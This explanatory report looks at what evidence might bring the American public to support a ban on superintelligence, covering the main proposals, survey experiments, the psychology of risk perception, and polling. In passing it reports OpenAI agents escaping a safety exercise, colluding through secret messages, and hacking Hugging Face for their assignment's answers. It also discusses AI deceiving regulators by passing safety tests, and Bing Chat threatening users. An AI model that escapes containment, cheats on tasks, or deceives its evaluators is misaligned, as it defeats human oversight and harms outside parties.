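# How much evidence would bring the public to support a ban on advanced AI

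## What a ban would be, who the public is, and what counts as evidence

A ban on advanced AI is a legal prohibition on building some class of AI systems, either permanently or until stated conditions hold. Most campaigners want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The United States has no such law. Two members of Congress proposed one in September 2026, and campaigners had been asking for something like it since 2023. Their chances of success depend partly on whether the public agrees with them, and on what could persuade people who don't.

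Two milder policies are often confused with a ban. A pause is a temporary halt to some AI development, with or without conditions for ending it. Mandatory standards are binding safety rules under which development may continue. Either can be hard to tell from a ban in practice. A pause might end only when developers meet a condition nobody knows how to meet, and a strict enough licensing agency might never license anything.

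In this report, "the public" means everyone without professional knowledge of AI, which is nearly all of any electorate. These people have to judge the danger by general reasoning, their own experience and what others tell them. Most surveys of their views on AI come from the United States, so findings about "the public" usually describe American adults or American voters. Petitions are a poor substitute for surveys because signatories choose themselves. A hundred thousand signatures show that a cause has supporters, but a random sample of a thousand adults gives a better estimate of how common those supporters are.

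### The proposals

The oldest of the main proposals is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the labs did not act quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter set no explicit test for when training could resume. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research, or to the use of systems already on the market.

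In October 2025 the institute issued a new one-sentence statement that set conditions instead of a time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the methods behind today's AI, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

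Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that "this is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This report still counts it as a ban because it would prohibit a class of systems until certain conditions are met. But Russell's reading matters for interpreting polls, because a respondent could support the same sentence while thinking of it as a safety rule. The second condition is unusual because it makes public opinion part of the legal test. If the public came to support superintelligence, one of the two obstacles to building it would be gone.

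Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas went further in September 2026. Their bill, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

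The bill's definition of superintelligence sets a lower bar than the institute's. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also ban some less capable systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, quotes a list of six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports others, including helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

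The sponsors themselves say today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Reason concludes the bill would outlaw models the leading labs already run. The quoted wording appears to cover those models, although Casar insists the bill would not pause all AI. In November he floated a narrower "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. So "banning superintelligence" can mean banning a system that does not exist yet or banning products people use at work, and survey respondents will rarely know which.

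### Believing, preferring and acting

Before public opinion can produce a ban, people have to believe that AI is dangerous and prefer a ban to other ways of dealing with the danger. They also have to rank the issue high enough, against prices, health care or immigration, for it to affect their vote or prompt them to call Congress. Political scientists call this ranking salience.

Some people who follow AI for a living need no more evidence of its danger but still object to the proposed remedy. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on this danger. He told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*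 (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He also wants an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone.

The gap between preference and action is harder to see, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that many ordinary people dislike AI enough to agree to a ban, but predicts that they will stop supporting one when it interferes with their laptops or gaming computers.

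As a hypothetical example, if 60% of adults believe AI is dangerous, half of those prefer a ban, and a tenth of that half would change their vote over it, then 3% of adults are exerting pressure. A news story could accurately give the figure as 60%, 30% or 3%, depending on which group it described. This chain is not the only route to supporting a ban, since some people will want one because of their jobs or their children and never form a view about extinction.

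Researchers measure belief by asking people how worried they are, or how likely they think AI is to wipe out or permanently disempower humanity (their extinction estimate). They measure preference by asking whether people support a policy or, more demandingly, by making them choose between two policies (a forced choice). They usually measure salience by asking what the most important problem facing the country is. A rise in one of these three is weak evidence of a rise in the others.

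### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence here means anything that might reasonably change a person's mind about whether AI is dangerous. There are five kinds, which differ in what they require of a non-expert.

Theoretical arguments are inferences from premises to a danger nobody has yet seen. For example, *Pause For Thought* relates the argument that a superintelligent system might trick its regulators into thinking it safe, so passing a safety test would prove little. A reader can follow this without technical knowledge but has no obvious way to check it.

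People who hear expert testimony judge the speaker more than the reasoning. When the Sanders-Casar bill came out, several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

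In a laboratory demonstration, researchers set up a situation, for instance by asking a model to hack a computer or spread copies of itself, and record what the model does. This shows that a behavior is possible, but skeptics can always answer that the researchers arranged it.

Real-world failures are harder to dismiss. The bill's sponsors cited one from July 2026. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked out how to reach the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and cooperated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers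 to their assignment. Although the episode began as a laboratory test, it counts as a real-world failure because the agents hacked an outside company.

The fifth kind is harm that people see in their own lives, such as a lost job, a child attached to a chatbot, or a data center at the end of the road. People don't need an expert to interpret it. But losing a job to AI, while good evidence that AI can do that job, is much less direct evidence that AI could take control from humanity. Only data can settle whether people draw the second conclusion from the first, or support a ban without it.

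### What a survey experiment adds

An ordinary poll records how a sample of people answer one wording of a question at one time. In a typical example, the poll that accompanied the 2025 statement, 30% of US adults said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be made safe and controlled, as reported in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Such a poll can measure how many people hold a view, but it cannot show what led them to it. If people who have heard Hinton's warnings are more supportive of a ban, the warnings may have persuaded them, or people who were already uneasy may have gone looking for warnings.

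A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to different information or wording and comparing their answers. Suppose 1,000 people read a neutral text about AI and another 1,000 read an expert's warning, and 40% of the first group and 46% of the second then support a ban. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, party and prior worry, so the gap of six percentage points is an estimate of the warning's effect. With groups of this size, the sampling error is about four points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from two to ten points.

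This method also has limits. Participants read a text they might have scrolled past outside the study, usually answer within minutes, and hear no reply from the other side. The measured effect is closer to an upper limit on what one message does than to a forecast of what a campaign will do, though a campaign can repeat its message.

### How people worried about AI came to ask the question

For years the people most afraid of superintelligence did not try to have it banned. *Our current big stupid*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, criticizes them for spending 2013 to 2023 responding to the problem of stopping people from building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI. According to the post, they thought it "gauche" to ask governments to make it illegal. One reader objected that the research was into building friendly AI, and that before ChatGPT so few people expected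 general AI soon that no politician would have listened. The objection seems fair for most of that decade, but it does little to defend them for the period after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely identified with the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, is an example of this change. According to a commenter on the post, he was still so pessimistic in early 2023 that he thought anyone who wanted to try AI policy should first try to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, just to learn how hard policy is. He then began giving podcast interviews.

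Another commenter reconstructed Yudkowsky's reasoning using rough numbers of their own. Suppose he once put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if people concentrated on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and at 99% if they concentrated on a ban. If he later revised these to 99% and 95%, a ban would become the better bet, though catastrophe would still be very likely. In this account, he changed his mind almost entirely because he lost confidence in alignment, since politics had come to look only slightly more promising. A researcher who instead came to put the risk under alignment at 10% would have good reason to continue technical work. A further commenter disputed the starting point, saying that Yudkowsky's estimate was already around 98% by early 2023. If so, the public's unexpected interest must explain more of the change.

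The 2023 letter made the argument public. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization that promotes evidence-based philanthropy, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. *Pause For Thought* reports that all the participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was, whether it could work, and whether it would help. They broadly agreed that, to enforce a pause, governments would forbid the largest models, track high-performance chips at home, and deny them to countries that refused to join. The essay sorts the participants into five camps.

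| Position | What it asks for | Who defended it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Labs stop for about six months | Nobody, though many participants had signed the letter | Labs may need that long to prepare the next model anyway; chips keep improving, so progress could jump when the pause ends |
| Surgical pause | Stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as the lead over rivals lasts | An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab | Nobody may recognize the moment or know the size of the lead |
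| Regulatory pause | Stop until an agency can vet new models, as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines | David Manheim, Thomas Larsen | A deceptive AI could pass the tests |
| Total stop | Halt frontier development altogether | Rob Bensinger | Other countries, better algorithms and cheaper hardware wear it away, perhaps within decades |
| No pause | Continue, and rely on safety research | Nora Belrose | It fails if alignment is harder than it looks |

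The campaigner Holly Elmore argued in an essay that her colleagues had a long history of working with companies and regulators and too little confidence in protests and advertising. She said the public in most Western countries already disliked AI and wanted to stop it. By the time the essay appeared, she was leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office. Others in the debate feared that mass pressure would push labs toward whatever safety work looked good, and that slogans would leave out any careful conditions. Belrose expected the decision about when to lift a pause to become a culture war, fought by a public that did not understand the arguments on either side.

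Campaigning then became more deliberate. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes the introduction to the 2025 statement, which gives the statement's purpose as creating common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that each opponent knows about the others, and knows that the others know. Creating it lets campaigners use existing opposition without new evidence about AI.

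*Our current big stupid* considers a scenario in which 40% of people realize that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population is losing its job every month. It predicts that the United States would then treat the manufacture of GPUs, the chips that train AI, like uranium enrichment. It argues that control would be feasible because making GPUs is, by its estimate, hundreds of times harder than enriching uranium, and that the field should study supply chains now to have a plan ready. One commenter worried that the issue would polarize before 40% of people were convinced, as Covid precautions did.

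The post's condition was that 40% be as frightened as its author, who was frightened enough to reorganize a research field. In the 2025 poll, 64% wanted superhuman AI never built, or built only once shown to be safe. That is well above 40%, and nobody treats GPUs like uranium, but a single poll question about policy does not measure how frightened people are.

### Whether a ban could hold

Much of the disagreement about feasibility concerns other countries. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that the history of nuclear weapons proved a pause was impossible, since many countries built them. Manheim cited successful arms treaties and the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals as evidence that a pause was possible, though he concluded that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued before. Matthew Barnett worried that nobody would be able to end a pause, and cited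 temporary moratoria that became permanent. Manheim also concluded that many opponents were objecting to something supporters had never proposed, and that most of the differences were about predictions rather than values. If he is right, evidence could in principle change minds on both sides.

By 2026 the same dispute had reached politicians and company heads. Sanders compares a deal with China to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. In September President Trump described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and according to Casar some in the tech industry resist a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario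 Amodei of Anthropic as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. A non-expert who accepts that condition could be entirely convinced that superintelligence is deadly and still oppose a ban by the United States alone. Evidence that China would also stop might change that person's answer, but more evidence of AI's danger would not.

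## How people without expertise judge an unfamiliar danger

Someone who would back a ban only if China joined it is weighing both how dangerous AI is and how much of that danger the ban would remove. They probably also have some view of what would be lost under a ban. Few people set these judgments out as a calculation, but doing so shows which kinds of evidence could change which minds, and the result can be compared with the shortcuts people actually use.

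### A benchmark

The model that follows is this report's own illustration. The numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anything.

The model starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a belief. In odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads that OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another company. They think such an incident had an 80% chance of happening by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so their odds double to 2 to 4 and their estimate rises to 33%. A friend who agrees on all the facts of the incident but thinks such incidents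 are equally likely either way should not change their estimate.

A second, independent incident of the same strength would raise the first reader's estimate to 50%, but a second article about the same incident would not. By the same rule and on the same assumptions, if no such incident had happened by now, the reader's estimate should have fallen from 20% to about 8%.

The rest of the model is a rule for choosing a policy. It needs six quantities:

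- p is the perceived chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.
- b and s are the shares of the risk that a ban and mandatory standards would remove.
- C_b and C_s are the costs of the ban and of the standards, including benefits forgone, in the same units as L.

A ban beats doing nothing if

p × L × b > C_b

and it beats mandatory standards only if

p × L × (b − s) > C_b − C_s

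Suppose p = 20%, L = 100, b = 0.9, s = 0.7, C_b = 12 and C_s = 2. The ban removes an expected loss of 18 and costs 12, so it is better than nothing. Standards remove an expected loss of 14 and cost 2. Compared with standards, the ban removes 4 more in expected loss but costs 10 more. This person should support a ban when a pollster asks about it alone and choose standards when offered both, which roughly matches the results of polls that force the choice.

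With everything else fixed, the ban wins once p passes 50%. Raising p from 20% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The ban also wins with p still at 20% if s falls below 0.4, so evidence that milder rules fail can favor a ban without new evidence of danger. For example, a leaked memo showing that a company had cheated on its safety tests might be weak evidence that superintelligence would be lethal but strong evidence that standards would fail.

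| Assumptions (otherwise as in the example) | Net benefit of standards | Net benefit of a ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 14 − 2 = 12 | 18 − 12 = 6 | Standards |
| p rises to 60% | 42 − 2 = 40 | 54 − 12 = 42 | Ban |
| s falls to 0.3 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 18 − 12 = 6 | Ban |
| p rises to 30%, s falls to 0.55 | 16.5 − 2 = 14.5 | 27 − 12 = 15 | Ban |
| p rises to 60%, b falls to 0.6 | 42 − 2 = 40 | 36 − 12 = 24 | Standards |
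| p falls to 2% | 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 | 1.8 − 12 = −10.2 | Neither |

Modest amounts of both kinds of evidence can succeed where either alone would fail. Raising p from 20% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7, and s then has to fall only to about 0.55. A rise of 30 points would be hard to achieve with one argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended a Harvard event on the subject raised their estimates by six points on average.

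The case where b falls to 0.6 represents the person who wants China to join the ban. If a ban by one country would remove less of the risk than standards would, a higher p only increases the advantage of standards over the ban.

The result also depends heavily on L. Someone who counts all future generations might set L at 1,000 with the same costs, and then the ban is better than standards once p exceeds 5%. Some disputes that seem to be about probabilities may really be about the size of L.

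Not everyone accepts such a calculation as a fair standard. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, criticized psychologists for judging ordinary reasoning by Bayesian statistics, which makes it look full of fallacies. Part of the objection is that many statisticians define probability as a long-run frequency and refuse to assign one to a unique event, such as human extinction. The objection has some force. The calculation helps keep separate questions separate, but people who depart from it are not necessarily irrational.

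### Ease of recall

Most people have no ready value for p. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one test, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of a word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that the letters appear twice as often in first place as in third. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

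People cannot recall examples of an event with no precedent. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead try to construct a story leading from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a compelling story comes to mind, and impossible if none does. Tversky and Kahneman thought people would consider only the simplest stories, and that one vivid story would make others harder to think of. This part of their paper is speculation, not backed by experiments in the paper, but it bears more directly on superintelligence than the rest.

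If people judge a danger by how easily they can imagine it, a campaign would do better to describe a believable sequence of steps than to repeat a probability. Most people can already picture a robot uprising from films, though that picture might make a duller, more plausible scenario harder to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman also guessed that a chess player tends to treat the opponent's strategy as fixed because the player's own plans come to mind more easily. If people do the same with AI, they will imagine a hostile system that does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it.

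An AI accident might make disaster easier to imagine, but it might also lead people to expect other AI accidents to be about the same size. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, who found that managers treated recently experienced floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about.

The letter result is solid, but the explanation for it is less secure. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalog of replication attempts, records a successful replication in 2016 with about 2,900 participants and an effect of half a standard deviation. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested availability against other explanations, including one in which people register how often vowels and consonants occur as classes. Repeating the experiment confirms that people make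 the error, but it can't show which explanation is right.

Psychologists have also tried to isolate the feeling of ease in recalling examples. In these experiments, some participants list a few examples of, say, their own assertive behavior, and others list many. Listing many is hard, and the theory is that people who find it hard conclude they are not very assertive. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled 142 papers on the effect. It found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations even after correcting for unpublished failures, according to a researcher's blog post, Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). But the post also describes a project that repeated 12 experiments on a large national sample, and the ease-of-retrieval experiment was the only one that failed to replicate. *Investigating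 the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* reports another failure, with 661 participants. Large samples deserve more weight here than many small ones, so the feeling of ease is a weak basis for predictions about AI.

People's judgments of a danger may depend more on what they remember than on how easily they remember it, and the usual assumption that those memories come from the news looks wrong. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, and suggested that news coverage was to blame. Textbooks have repeated this ever since. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland.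 Media coverage favored dramatic deaths in all three datasets, but people overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones only in the original, and the pooled data gave evidence that this distortion does not exist.

People seem to judge a risk by relying on cases among their own family, friends and acquaintances. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, found that counting such cases predicted people's judgments best, while cases from the media played a negligible role. The samples were small (between 33 and 85 people in each of the European studies), and the 2012 participants were students.

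If people also judge AI more by what happens to people they know than by media coverage, headlines about a rogue system should persuade them less than campaigners hope, and a neighbor's layoff should persuade them more. But the pattern may not hold for superintelligence, because nobody knows a victim of it, whereas everyone can recall enough deaths to roughly judge the common causes. People might conclude that the risk is zero, or rely on the kinds of films and news stories they would ignore when judging heart disease.

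### Dread and other feelings

People mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths. Starting in the late 1970s, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the result is certain to be fatal, and how well anyone understands the hazard. Dread and unfamiliarity explained most of the variation in these ratings, and dread better predicted how risky people judged a hazard to be. Pachur and colleagues cite the most famous example, in which respondents expected nuclear power to cause the fewest deaths of the hazards they rated but judged it the riskiest.

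This can be reasonable, because the benchmark multiplies p by L, and someone who worries about a reactor that will probably never melt down may be giving proper weight to L. It becomes a mistake when dread also raises their estimate of p, because they are then counting the same fear twice.

Superintelligence, as its critics describe it, should score near the top on both qualities. It would be involuntary, deadly and uncontrollable, and nobody has seen one. The theory therefore predicts that even people who think catastrophe unlikely will strongly demand protection. A survey experiment gives this some support. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals with varying features. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 points,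 about four times the gap for either of the other features. The preference was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, as unpredictable and as likely to affect them personally. It was modest in India and too small to distinguish from chance in China. None of the proposals was a ban, so the experiment shows that people want safety but not how much of it they would want.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked 1,099 US adults about perceived risk, trust and policy, including bans. Perceived risk was by far the best predictor of policy support. After allowing for trust and demographics, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with 0.59 standard deviations more support for banning advanced AI and 0.49 more for slowing AI down. The slightly larger figure for bans fits the theory.

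The survey has two limitations. It measured everything at once, so some people may have reported high risk because they already wanted a ban. Also, only one of the four items in the risk scale concerned extinction. That item drew the least agreement, averaging 3.9 on a seven-point scale, just below the midpoint, while harm to future generations averaged 5.1. The risk scale probably measures general unease about AI more than fear of extinction.

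Ordinary AI products, by contrast, tend to make AI seem less dangerous. Chatbots are familiar and often helpful, people choose to use them, and a survey respondent asked about "AI" may well think of one. As people get used to these products, AI as a whole should seem less strange, even if nobody understands superintelligence any better.

Slovic later generalized from dread to feelings of every kind. According to the affect heuristic, as it is now called, people judge how dangerous a thing is from their overall feeling about it. One sign of this is that people tend to rate activities they see as beneficial as low in risk, and vice versa, although many useful technologies are dangerous. In the benchmark, p and C_b are independent, so an AI researcher can consistently believe that superintelligence would cure most diseases and might kill everyone. If the affect heuristic is right, most people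 will find it hard to keep both beliefs. Good news about AI in medicine would then lower their estimate of the danger, although it is logically relevant only to the cost of a ban.

The influence of feelings seems to depend on the question people are asked. When Pachur and colleagues compared recalled cases with dread, recalled cases best predicted judgments of how many people a hazard kills. Dread mattered relatively more when they asked how much public money should go to saving one person from a hazard, or which of two hazards carried the higher risk of dying. For AI, this suggests that a frightening message could increase support for government action while barely changing the probability people give for extinction, so a survey that measured only the probability would miss the effect. Frightening messages have limits, because people avoid thinking about death, and their difficulty grasping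 exponential growth makes the danger seem further away than it may be.

### Trust in institutions

A non-expert who can't check a claim about AI has to decide whom to believe. A warning is strong evidence only when the speaker would be unlikely to give it if the danger weren't real. In Bayesian terms, the same warning can have a likelihood ratio of 5 from one person and 1 from another. A listener who thinks a company exaggerates how powerful its products are in order to impress investors will learn very little when its chief executive calls those products dangerous.

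Trust also affects what people expect of policies. Trust in AI companies should lower p, because people who trust the companies expect them to handle the problem themselves. Trust in government should raise b and s, because people who trust the government expect it to enforce whatever it passes. Bullock and colleagues' results partly matched these predictions. With perceived risk held constant, people with more trust in government were slightly more favorable to a ban (0.12 standard deviations) and to slowing down (0.16), and people with more trust in AI technology were less favorable to both. People with more trust in the companies were less favorable to slowing down, but their support for a ban did not detectably differ.

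The finding about trust in government is too fragile to base a campaign on. On its own, the government-trust score has almost no correlation with support for a ban. A relationship appears only in comparisons between people who have the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI. Two of the three questions behind the score also ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is closer to a belief about b and s than to trust in the usual sense. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation, and found no relationship between their answers and their trust in government or technology firms. The two teams asked different questions in different years, so neither result rules out the other.

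Distrust of government undermines faith in bans as well as in standards, so it may not help campaigners for a ban. If it halved both b and s in the worked example, the ban would remove an expected loss of only 9 at a cost of 12, making it worse than doing nothing. The more specific belief that standards would fail where a prohibition would succeed does help a ban.

Some evidence suggests that people consider whether existing rules work. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) mapped the links between attitudes in survey data on European Union rules. Whether people thought current EU regulation was appropriate was among the best predictors of whether they supported legal requirements for AI. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about the rules, but this did not translate directly into support. These findings fit the idea that evidence about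 whether existing rules work matters in its own right. However, the respondents were judging ordinary regulation, and thinking the rules are too weak is very different from thinking nobody should build advanced AI.

### Group identity

People may also decide whom to trust depending on whose side they think that person is on. The best-known work on this is by the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, who use the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit their group's values. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010) examines why the public stays divided on questions where most scientists agree. The study surveyed 1,500 US adults, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. UPI (2010) reported that people were much more likely to regard a scientist with elite credentials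 as an expert if the scientist's position matched their own values. Each group had a different idea of what most scientists believed, and nobody thought of themselves as rejecting science. No group's idea was more accurate than the others'.

Opinion on AI has so far not divided the way the theory predicts. Kahan describes people with individualistic values as attached to commerce and industry and therefore skeptical of environmental risks, and people with egalitarian values as readier to believe that industry does harm. If the theory applies to AI, the first group should dismiss warnings about it and the second should accept them. But Bullock and colleagues found that conservatives were, if anything, slightly more favorable to a ban, and found no political difference in support for slowing AI down. In the seven-country survey, left-right ideology predicted neither support for regulating AI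 nor the kind of regulation people wanted.

The most likely explanation is that views on AI danger do not yet mark people as members of either side. Cultural cognition is a theory about issues on which the groups have already taken positions. Both surveys came before September 2026, when the proposed US ban gained two prominent sponsors on the left, so their results may not last.

The meaning of Kahan's results is also disputed. Someone with good reason to believe that a risk is small should think less of a scientist who calls it large, just as most people would think less of a geographer who said the Earth was flat. So people who rate a scientist by the scientist's conclusion may be protecting their group or applying what they already believe. If group loyalty is the obstacle, hearing the same evidence from someone on their own side should persuade them. That will help less if the obstacle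 is prior belief, which will take more evidence to change.

### How much proof to require

Even people who agree on the evidence can disagree about how much of it a government needs before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several calls for a high standard. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, arguing that regulation must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new rules until researchers know how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for strong evidence before "highly committal policy". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful, because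 there are no past cases to calibrate against. If they are right, nobody can justify any value of p, so the benchmark cannot be applied.

There is a good case for requiring strong evidence. Without that requirement, anybody who can describe a large enough loss can justify almost any prohibition, since a big L makes up for a tiny p. In the example, a ban also costs six times as much as standards.

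Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is biased, because the companies that hold it choose what to release. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure before they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings. In the earlier calculation, the fall from 20% to 8% after a period without incidents is justified only if outsiders would have heard about an incident. If companies can keep incidents quiet, a lack of reported incidents has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives people almost no reason to lower their estimate.

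They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades calling for more research before any regulation, in language very close to that of today's AI debate. They note that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues' most important point is that waiting for evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies have little reason to document their own dangers, and lawyers commonly advise them not to, since a written warning can make them lose a lawsuit. The government will wait indefinitely if it requires proof of harm before mandating disclosure, when only disclosure would supply that proof. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their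 systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They propose 15 process measures, including registration of large models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These measures are relatively cheap, and they are more useful the less anyone knows about the risks.

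The argument from Casper and colleagues is less helpful to campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, because a ban is among the most substantive forms of regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. Their reasoning supports rules that would produce evidence, which might then support or undermine a ban. A ban would itself cut off some evidence, because researchers couldn't test systems that developers weren't allowed to build.

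Supporters of a ban can answer that some evidence arrives too late to use. If weaker systems fail in visible ways that predict how stronger ones will behave, process rules should reveal the danger in time, and it makes sense to start with them. But if a capable system would behave well in every test until nobody could stop it, no realistic standard of proof would be met before the catastrophe. The 2025 statement against superintelligence addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. It would prohibit development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

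The public's preference for safety over innovation suggests that many people would lean toward caution in deciding where to put the burden of proof, though this is uncertain. In the same seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that this preference was weaker among respondents with high levels of education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Officials and legislators mostly come from that group, so they may well demand more proof than the public would.

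## What the public already believes about dangerous AI

Americans were uneasy about AI well before Congress had a ban to consider. In US polls, about two-thirds think AI is developing too fast, at least as many want more regulation, and opinion on several measures is about where it was in 2023. It is much harder to tell how many expect AI to wipe out humanity, because the results range from 4% to nearly half, depending on the question.

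### Concern, speed, rules and trust

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a late-June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 52% felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March phone poll of 1,397 adults. Asked "How concerned are you about AI", 80% answered very (38%) or somewhat (42%). The results are compatible because Pew made people weigh concern against excitement, while Quinnipiac asked about each separately. In Quinnipiac's poll, 35% were also excited, so at least 15% were both.

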